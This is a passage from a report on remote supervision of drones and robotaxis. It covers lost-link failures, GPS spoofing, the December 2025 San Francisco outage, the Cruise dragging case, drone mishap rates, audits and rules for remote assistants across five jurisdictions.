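Software can catch some of these errors by checking the stored route against a terrain map and the remaining fuel whenever the drone enters a new area. Crews can also confirm the route at every handover. After the 2006 Nogales crash, the NTSB recommended lost-link routes that protect people on the ground, give the crew a good chance of restoring the link, and lead to a safe landing if the crew can't reconnect. These routes also depend on a working aircraft, and the Nogales drone's engine had stopped.

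### Drones that did not follow the plan

On September 13, 2009, a crew lost control of a Reaper flying a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force announced that one of its crewed aircraft had shot the drone down over a remote area in the north because it had stayed on a course out of Afghan airspace. According to later accounts, an F-15E fighter hit the drone's engine with a missile, and the drone's crew regained contact in time to steer it into a mountain. The Air Force did not explain in its announcement why the Reaper had not turned onto a lost-link route.

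In August 2010, an uncrewed Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but the Navy said a software problem prevented this. The helicopter flew 23 miles toward Washington and entered restricted airspace before its crew regained control from another ground station. In January 2017, the Army lost contact with a Shadow drone over southern Arizona. Days later, someone found it in a tree in Colorado, more than 600 miles away.

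Russia apparently had a case similar to the 2009 shootdown in October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot down one of its own side's S-70 drones over eastern Ukraine. Russia gave no official explanation, but the usual account is that the drone's operators had lost control of it and the fighter pilot wanted to keep Ukraine from capturing it.

These cases show that an operator needs some way to stop a vehicle that doesn't follow its plan. An air force can shoot down an empty aircraft over a mountain, but a robotaxi company needs a method that is safe with a passenger in the car. The cases don't show how often lost-link procedures fail, because a drone that circles for ten minutes and reconnects rarely makes the news.

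### Jamming and false position signals

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Spoofing replaces it with a believable false one, most often a satellite-navigation signal such as GPS. A drone can usually detect jamming because the signal disappears. Spoofing can be more dangerous because the drone may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error, even while following its lost-link route correctly.

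In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin showed in an authorized test that false civilian GPS signals could make a small hovering drone drop toward the ground. In 2011, Iran had displayed a captured US RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's link and fed it false positions until it landed, while US officials blamed a malfunction. No public evidence shows which account is true. After a drone crashed in an Estonian field in August 2025, Estonian officials said it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian interference had pushed off course.

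Military aircraft have encrypted navigation signals that are much harder to imitate. A drone can also compare its satellite position with one calculated from its motion sensors, and stop relying on the satellites if the two suddenly diverge. The calculated position drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour with a good aircraft unit and much faster with a cheap one, so it is best used to reach a safe area soon after the satellites become unreliable. A jammer may block both the link and the satellite signals, so the lost-link plan needs a separate branch for losing both.

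False positions should be less of a problem for a robotaxi that locates itself by matching its surroundings to a detailed map, but jamming its cellular connection would still cut it off from remote staff. A backup subscription with a second phone company helps if the first company's network has a fault, but not if a jammer or a power cut affects both.

### Where a stopped car is safe

A car that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, the counterpart to a drone's holding area. If its sensors fail beside an empty curb, stopping is clearly right, and the passenger loses only some time. But a car that stops on a highway ramp may cause a crash, and one that stops outside a fire station may delay help to someone else.

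*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers have treated stopping as safe because it lowers the risk of a collision, without asking what the stopped vehicle obstructs. It lists eleven public incidents. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. In another, several cars pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

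The list supports their main point, but less clearly than the title suggests. In four of the eleven cases, the car caused the problem by moving, such as when one drove away from police during a traffic stop. The list also leaves out the many stops that probably prevented crashes, so it cannot show how often stopping is the wrong choice. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognize officers' gestures and spoken instructions, and to get more guidance from remote staff. Cars that could follow a firefighter's directions would be a real improvement. More remote guidance would help when one car has trouble, but not when remote staff are already overwhelmed.

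Bryant Walker Smith, who wrote about the San Francisco traffic jams for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, has for years called for a "floor" under the minimal risk condition, a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. This would keep a company from counting every stop as a success. SAE's definitions distinguish level 3 automation, which may need a person to take over, from level 4, which must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong in level 3.

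### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the outage had knocked out cellular networks. The fullest account of what the cars did is Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side, based on records from dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff.

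| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and has to move it to let other units in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
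| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for help rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters are sent to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area; a Waymo car blocks one of the fire units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
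| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its effort to park or recall the fleet |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The backlog of confirmation requests formed even though Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that requested confirmation waited at the intersection for an answer, so the remote assistant was in the loop for that request.

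Waymo did not explain why requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. The sun had just set, and an unlit signal is harder to see at night, but evening traffic and the spreading disorder could also have caused the increase.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Like a drone's preloaded route that has gone out of date, the rule had made sense earlier, when the fleet was small, but it stayed in place until hundreds of cars applied it on the same evening.

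Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, left the car unable to proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing misreported the stops as "over 1500 robotaxis". More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but staff or responders had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

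Waymo cautions that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car queuing behind other traffic may also have counted. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, but the company keeps the detailed data on their length and location confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a typical stop lasted or how many of the cars were in someone's way.

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The large majority of those 911 calls were unrelated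 to robotaxis, so SFMTA does not blame Waymo for all the trouble that evening.

The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo probably made things worse by being slow to suspend rides. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, called the event an "operational management failure", and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that its protocol was to get riders to their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These are understandable reasons for finishing trips already under way, but much weaker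 reasons for accepting new ones, since every new trip could put another car at a dark intersection.

Most of the incidents reported to the city came after the suspension, because cars without passengers still had to get off the streets. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't immediately clear the roads, so managers have to act well before the queue becomes unmanageable.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. The company can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars at dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should prevent the same backlog from recurring, but it also removes a human check from intersections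 where the system would previously have been unsure. Waymo should therefore publish how its cars perform at those intersections without that check.

Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address, but Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it showed the need to regulate remote operations. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The city has the better case because Waymo's changes deal mainly with dark traffic signals, and the next large stoppage had a different cause.

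### July 4 and the Wuhan shutdown

California tightened its rules in 2026. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A company that receives such an order has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The emergency provisions took effect on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

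Three days later, crowds leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the roads through the Presidio, a large park beside it. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people nearby said they had lost phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a good connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Neither Waymo nor the news reports established which problem mattered more.

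Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some of the cars ran out of charge and some needed towing. A stopped car cannot wait indefinitely because its computers and sensors still need power. A company should therefore set a minimum charge for entering a crowded event, just as a drone crew keeps fuel in reserve for the flight home.

San Francisco's mayor asked the state to set robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking responders. In November, several Waymo cars stalled again in streets flooded by heavy rain, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets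 Flooded* (2026).

Just before 9 p.m. on March 31, 2026, robotaxis began stopping in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan, with no blackout or crowd to trigger the failure. The cars were run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

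FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent said the network had failed, and the passenger got out. The article, published in September, also noted that the company had not published the cause or its fixes.

The column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were. This matches what the agent told the passenger, but it is not an official finding. If it is correct, Apollo Go's plan was for cars to stop when they detected a lost link, without first driving to a safe place. The column also describes a draft national standard that would directly address the suspected fault by requiring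 cars to use their onboard systems to handle unstable communications or the loss of remote assistance.

China suspended new robotaxi approvals a few weeks after the shutdown. Users reported that they could book cars again in parts of Wuhan from August. But in November, local officials said the company was still running road tests before a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

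### The Cruise dragging case

When stopped robotaxis block streets, companies face pressure to move them quickly. The accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian shows how moving a stopped car quickly can cause harm. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds, with her underneath. Its software had lost track of her and misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the standard response was to pull out of the lane.

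The car started to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping, long before Cruise's remote center in Arizona could answer its request for help. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman 20 feet, until its wheels slipped so much that the system registered a fault and stopped the car. The maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The center received a video clip within seconds and another soon after. Both showed the first impact but not the dragging. The center's staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian, but the investigation found no sign that they or Cruise called emergency services. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. When responders arrived, they had to ask the center, through the car's voice link, to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

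Staff at Cruise's headquarters first heard of a "minor" collision and did not reclassify it as a major one with an injury until two hours after the crash. By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. The investigators found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employees had known about the dragging earlier, although the company's contractors at the scene had good reason to suspect it.

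No remote assistant could have stopped the car in the fraction of a second before it moved, so the car needed a rule that made it wait. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over because the public and city officials had criticized its cars for blocking lanes.

### A contingency checklist

1. Choose a safe action for each kind of place. The table gives a starting point, which a company should adapt to its own streets and test. The car needs enough working equipment to carry out these actions, so it should have backup steering, braking and computing that can at least get it out of traffic.

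| Where the car is | What it should do if no answer arrives |
|---|---|
| Street with free space at the curb | Pull over and park |
| Intersection with dark signals | Treat it as a four-way stop, cross when clear, and park beyond it |
| Freeway | Continue at a safe speed to a wide shoulder or an exit |
| Ramp, rail crossing or fire-station driveway | Enter only if there is room to leave, and clear it before stopping |
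| Edge of an emergency scene | Leave by a clear route, or stop and let responders move the car |
| Street that may be flooded | Stop short of the water and turn back if the way is clear |
| Any place, after a collision that may involve a person | Stay still until someone has checked under and around the car |

2. Give one person on every shift the authority to halt or reroute the fleet without asking an executive. Set the trigger in advance, such as a maximum wait for an answer, and include parking the cars already on the road. Regulators may also order a halt. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after problems in construction zones, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. A company should be able to carry out such an order within minutes.

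3. Keep a backup center with its own power and network connections, far enough away that one disaster will not disable both. The Fire Scout's crew regained control from a second ground station. A center that runs the same software may fail at the same moment as the first, so staff also need a simpler way to send the fleet a basic command.

4. Give responders a direct line, with its own staff who do not also answer the cars' requests. Have the city call it without warning, on busy nights as well as quiet ones, and time how long staff take to answer and to move the car. Responders also need a quick way to move a car by hand when the phone network is down.

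5. Rehearse surges with the city. In a simulation, cut the connection to several hundred cars, remove some of the assistants and add a fire that needs a clear route. Send the requests all at once, because hourly averages hide the longest waits. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the San Francisco jams were blocking others, so staff should practice deciding which car to free first. Repeat the exercise whenever the fleet or service area grows substantially, and check whether any car is still following a rule written for a smaller fleet.

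## Checking supervision through records, audits and rules

Rehearsals show how staff handle planned failures. To learn how well supervision works on ordinary days, an organization has to record failures, find their causes, and compare their number with the amount of flying or driving. The US military does this for its drones under rules it wrote for crewed aircraft. Robotaxi companies report their crashes to the government but publish very little about how well their remote staff perform.

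### How the Air Force investigates a lost drone

The military calls accidents mishaps and sorts them into classes by the harm they do. Class A is the most serious, and Classes B, C and D cover progressively smaller losses. The Pentagon raised the cost threshold for Class A from $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and to $2.5 million in 2019. Enemy shootdowns do not count as mishaps.

After a serious mishap, the Air Force normally runs two investigations. Safety investigators try to prevent the next accident. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not punish anyone based on what those witnesses say. A separate accident investigation board then gathers evidence that can go to the public, relatives and the courts. The board's president gives an opinion on the cause. Federal law keeps that opinion out of lawsuits over the accident.

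The public reports can be very specific. In December 2024 the U.S. Air Force lost a Reaper and never recovered the wreck. Its board found by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that a coupling had failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine. In the data logs, two onboard computers reported different but accurate speeds, which can happen only if the propeller has come loose.

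Another Reaper crashed in the Middle East in August 2025 while a crew in South Dakota was controlling it. According to Task & Purpose, the public first heard of the crash when the board released its report. The board blamed a damaged wire in the fuel system and found that the crew, who tried twice to restart the engine, could not have saved the aircraft. The report left out where the drone came down. This reporting is slow and omits some details, but outsiders can learn from it whether the crew contributed to a loss.

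### Why the Predator and Reaper rates fell

The published rates do not all cover the same aircraft.

| Fiscal year | Aircraft | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Predator | About 32 |
| 2011 | Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk | 3.8 (13 mishaps) |
| 2016 | All Air Force drones | 3.58 |
| 2017 | Reaper | 1.4 (4 mishaps in 292,000 hours) |
| 2023 | All Air Force drones | 2.91 |

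The fall from 32 to below 4 is far too large to be chance. By 2011 the drones' rate was lower than the F-16's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. Smaller changes are much weaker evidence. With only four mishaps, the Reaper's underlying rate in 2017 could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.5. In 2023, drones still had about two and a half times as many serious mishaps per hour as crewed aircraft, whose rate was 1.18 according to Air Force Times (2024).

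Ken Pascoe, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, credited the long decline in the mishap rate to better design and re-engineered systems. Air Force Times (2018) pointed to operators' growing experience and the increase in flight hours, and noted that the number of mishaps had stayed about level since 2011 while the rate fell. Both explanations are plausible, but the rate doesn't show how much each contributed, because crews gained experience while engineers were improving the aircraft.

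Longer missions could also lower the rate without making anything safer. Suppose a drone crashes once in every 1,000 landings and never at any other time. If each mission lasts 10 hours, 100,000 hours of flying include 10,000 landings and 10 crashes. If each mission lasts 20 hours, the same number of flying hours includes 5,000 landings and 5 crashes. Raising the cost threshold for Class A accidents has a similar effect, because some accidents no longer qualify.

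The choice of years also affects the apparent trend. Figures that the Pentagon gave Congress show that the rate of severe accidents across all military aviation rose 55% in the four years to 2024. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025. An official who changed crew training in 2024 could credit the training for that low count, but would need to compare similar units with and without it to show that it helped.

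### Fourteen questions from Senator Markey

No public record of robotaxi supervision comes close to the Air Force's accident reports, and Senator Edward J. Markey's 2026 investigation was an attempt to start one. His letter asked each of the seven companies 14 questions, covering how often remote staff help, where they work, their qualifications, communication delay and cybersecurity. His staff then sent follow-up questions. His office's main finding was that no company would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. The other four findings concerned Waymo's staff abroad, US driver's licenses, communication delay, and the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office added that each company sets its own limit on delay, and that Motional has a few assistants whose disabilities keep them from getting a license.

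This method is limited because nobody inspected the companies' records and a single senator cannot force anyone to answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren had more success with the Pentagon, which gave her office the unflattering accident figures at her request, as PBS News reports. The Pentagon had reasons to cooperate that robotaxi companies lack, since it depends on Congress for its budget and already had the numbers in a standard form.

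Waymo's reason is confidentiality. Markey's office does not report what reasons the other six gave, if any.

Rudin and colleagues, who recommend against using the number to measure safety at all, make the best argument for withholding it. Suppose a parked truck blocks a two-lane road, and a car would have to cross a double yellow line to pass it. One company has its cars stop and get a remote assistant's permission, while another has tested its software thoroughly on this maneuver and lets its cars go ahead. Both fleets may pass every truck safely, but the first will record far more requests. The first fleet might even be safer, because its company is more cautious about what the software may do alone.

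They are right that a raw count is not a fair way to rank companies, and Markey's office goes too far when it treats frequency as a test of "true" autonomy. But outsiders need the count to work out how often errors will occur. If assistants give a dangerous wrong answer once in 100,000 requests, a fleet with 10,000 requests a day will have one every ten days, and a fleet with 500,000 will have five every day. An error rate is of little use without the number of requests, so companies should publish both.

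### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo publishes a good deal about its crashes. On its data hub, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo calculates that, over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or 841 fewer.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most and, for crashes with any injury, for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. The comparison leaves out human crashes on freeways. The method has passed peer review, and Waymo publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation.

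Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The smaller overall reduction is consistent with the earlier finding, because this study includes many minor collisions that injure nobody.

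This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole operation crashes less than ordinary drivers do. The operation includes the cars, the remote assistants, the mechanics and the managers who decide where the cars may go. The result therefore can't show how much the assistants contribute:

observed crashes = crashes without remote help − crashes that help prevents + crashes that help causes

Ten observed crashes could mean that remote staff prevented none and caused none, or that the cars alone would have had 14 and staff prevented seven and caused three. Better answers from staff would save lives in the second case, but the crash total can't distinguish it from the first.

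The small number of serious crashes makes the problem even harder to see. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Even if a remote assistant's mistake had caused one of those three, the overall result would still look excellent.

The calculation leaves out many of the harms in which remote staff play a part. It does not count the car that passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street, because the car hit no one, or a stopped car that delays an ambulance, because that is not a crash. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police data on human drivers do not count vehicles that avoided contact. That is a fair way to match the two sets of data, but it can exclude serious injuries. In San Francisco in 2024, a moped rider fell after a remote assistant misread a red light. If the rider had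 broken a leg, the injury would not have counted.

A company could estimate the missing terms. For a random sample of requests, its engineers could simulate what the car would have done with no answer and with the opposite answer. They could also send the recording of each request to another assistant who does not know the original answer. The estimates would be rough because simulated pedestrians do not react exactly as real ones do, but they would apply to the assistants rather than to the whole company.

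### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete an independent audit of its remote assistance. TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo trains its assistants and carries out the work, and spent several days watching operations on site. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, on the uses of remote assistance.

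TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument and evidence the company uses to decide that its cars are safe enough to drive without anyone at the wheel. The audit used the international standard ISO 15026-2 and another of the consortium's guides.

Auditors who visit can find problems that a letter to a senator would not reveal, such as a training course that exists only on paper or a procedure that staff ignore when they are busy. But these auditors compared the work with the industry's own guidance, which assumes that remote assistance is not safety-critical. Koopman disputes that assumption. Waymo's announcement gives no request frequency, answer times or error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditors measured any of them.

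Sound procedures do not guarantee good results. Two months after the announcement, a remote assistant wrongly told the Austin car that no school bus was signaling. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's program for first responders before it looked at remote assistance, yet emergency dispatchers spent long periods on hold with the company during the San Francisco outage that December. Neither failure proves that the auditors did their job badly, since a company can follow every step of its process and still have too few people to answer the phones. Future audits should include tests with known right answers and a simulated surge in requests, and the auditor should publish the scores.

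### MITRE's ten measures

Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of how well an operations center performs. They want companies to divide each measure by miles driven, fleet size, number of operators or something similar, and to note every software update so that a sudden change stands out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle response time | Time from an unplanned stop in the road until the car moves or someone retrieves it | Cars that should have stayed put |
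| Vehicle recovery events | Trips by local staff to fix or tow a car | How much the car obstructed meanwhile |
| Emergency responder disruptions | Responders who had to change route or work around a car | Cases that responders were too busy to report |
| Collisions involving remote assistance | Crashes soon after a remote assistant took part | Dangerous answers that happened to hurt nobody |
| Forced minimal risk maneuvers | Times staff ordered a car to stop safely | Times they should have done so |
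| Avoidance area implementation time | Time to tell the fleet to keep out of an area | Whether the chosen area was right |
| Avoidance area violations | Cars that entered or were already inside such an area | Harm done by cars detouring around it |
| Repeated incidents | New cases of a problem the company already knew about | Problems nobody has identified yet |
| Operations center downtime | Hours without the center's functions | Slow service that never quite stops |
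| Fleet downtime | Hours when the fleet cannot run | Whether suspending service was the safer choice |

The repeated-incidents measure is probably the most useful, because it would have flagged the Austin school bus passings that continued after the 2025 recall. It is also harder to game than fleet downtime, which companies could reduce by keeping their cars running during a blackout.

The proposal would have companies publish the full distribution of how long cars stay stopped, instead of counting only stops longer than two minutes. This would clearly improve on the public figures for the San Francisco outage, which use the two-minute cutoff.

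None of the ten measures counts wrong answers. Every week, an assistant could let cars pass school buses that were loading children, and the collision measure would stay at zero until a car hit a child. Companies also need to measure the share of answers that a later reviewer finds dangerous, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Rules in five jurisdictions

Governments differ most in whether they regulate the remote worker, the company or only the crash.

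| Jurisdiction | Who may supervise | Records and reports | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No specific standard for remote assistants | Crash reports to NHTSA | Mostly a matter for state law |
| California | Staff of a company with a state permit | Police notices of traffic violations go to the company, which passes them to the state | The company receives the notice; courts decide injury claims |
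| Britain | A licensed operator, once the full scheme starts | Duty to give regulators safety information | The insurer pays first, then can recover from others |
| Germany | A qualified "technical supervisor" | Stored data on each intervention | The vehicle's keeper, with compulsory insurance |
| China | Remote safety staff whom the operator has trained | Data from at least 90 seconds before a crash | Varies; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager |

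**United States.** NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, within days if they are serious. It sets no requirements for remote assistants' training, location or staffing ratio. Companies do not have to report a remote assistant's wrong answer if it does not lead to a crash. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case if passed.

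California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where a company may deploy its cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. According to a Waymo filing, a company that materially changes its operations may have to update its passenger safety plan. The department's 2018 rules for driverless testing already required companies to train their remote operators and to certify that each held the right class of license. The 2026 revision distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance and adds the deadlines for answering emergency responders. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. The notice carries no fine, but the department can consider it when reviewing the company's permit.

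Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no responsible person in the car. The Act leaves training and staffing to later regulations. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots under separate permits from 2026. Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much like the Air Force's safety investigators. In 2023, the Law Commission recommended that Britain prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British police could do little about a driver in another country. The recommendation did not cover remote assistance, and it is not law.

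Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered driverless vehicles since 2021 and describes the remote worker's job most precisely. A technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and to approve a maneuver that the vehicle proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical or engineering qualification and a driving license, which is much stricter than any US company's requirements. The law does not set a number of vehicles per supervisor. The vehicle's keeper is liable for harm even without fault and must also insure the supervisor. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

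China's transport ministry limits each remote worker to three cars, the clearest staffing rule in the five jurisdictions. The limit comes from trial guidelines, not a statute, and cities write much of the binding law. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for harm when the car is at fault, and can then claim against whoever caused a defect. Since 2021, national rules for road tests and demonstration services have required companies to store several kinds of data, including any remote commands, from at least 90 seconds before a crash or failure.

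Rules that require remote workers to have a driving license or an engineering degree, or that limit each worker to three cars, are easy to check but only loosely related to how well workers answer the cars' questions. Germany's and China's record-keeping rules are more promising because they let an investigator see what a worker told the car.

### A minimum record for each request

German law already requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever a technical supervisor intervenes, including the car's position, the maneuvers the supervisor approved, external commands, and network delay and capacity. It does not require a copy of what the supervisor saw. Without that copy, an investigator cannot tell whether the supervisor misread a clear image or responded sensibly to a poor one. A robotaxi record should contain at least six items.

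| Item | What the company should keep | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, the choices offered, and the software's own estimate | Whether the question was ambiguous, and how unsure the car was |
| Information shown | The video and sensor picture as they appeared on the screen, with any frozen or missing parts | Whether the assistant could have seen the right answer |
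| Answer | The choice or path, any correction, and an anonymous code for the assistant | Whether errors cluster around one person, one center or one type of question |
| Answer time | When the camera took the picture, when the request joined the queue, when someone opened it, and when the reply arrived | Whether the delay came from the network, the queue or the person |
| The car's check | What the software tested, and whether it accepted, changed or rejected the answer | Whether the safeguard worked |
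| Outcome | The car's movements for the next minute or so, and any crash, violation or complaint | Whether the answer was right, and what it led to |

In the Austin case, this record would show whether the flashing lights were visible on the assistant's screen, the software's estimate of the probability that the bus was signaling, and whether the car ran any check before it set off.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A fleet that sends 3,000 requests an hour and saves a 20-megabyte clip for each would produce about 1.4 terabytes a day, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the clips show faces, license plates and sometimes the inside of the car. A company could delete most of them after a few weeks and keep only those connected with a crash, a complaint or a review.

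Someone also has to check the records before there is a crash. Reviewers who check 1,000 random answers and find no dangerous error can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. In the same fleet, a rate of 0.3% would mean nine dangerous answers an hour. Most random requests will concern things like dirty seats, so reviewers should take extra samples of the questions where a wrong answer sets a stopped car moving. The regulator should draw the sample, because a company that chooses which answers to submit could submit only good ones.
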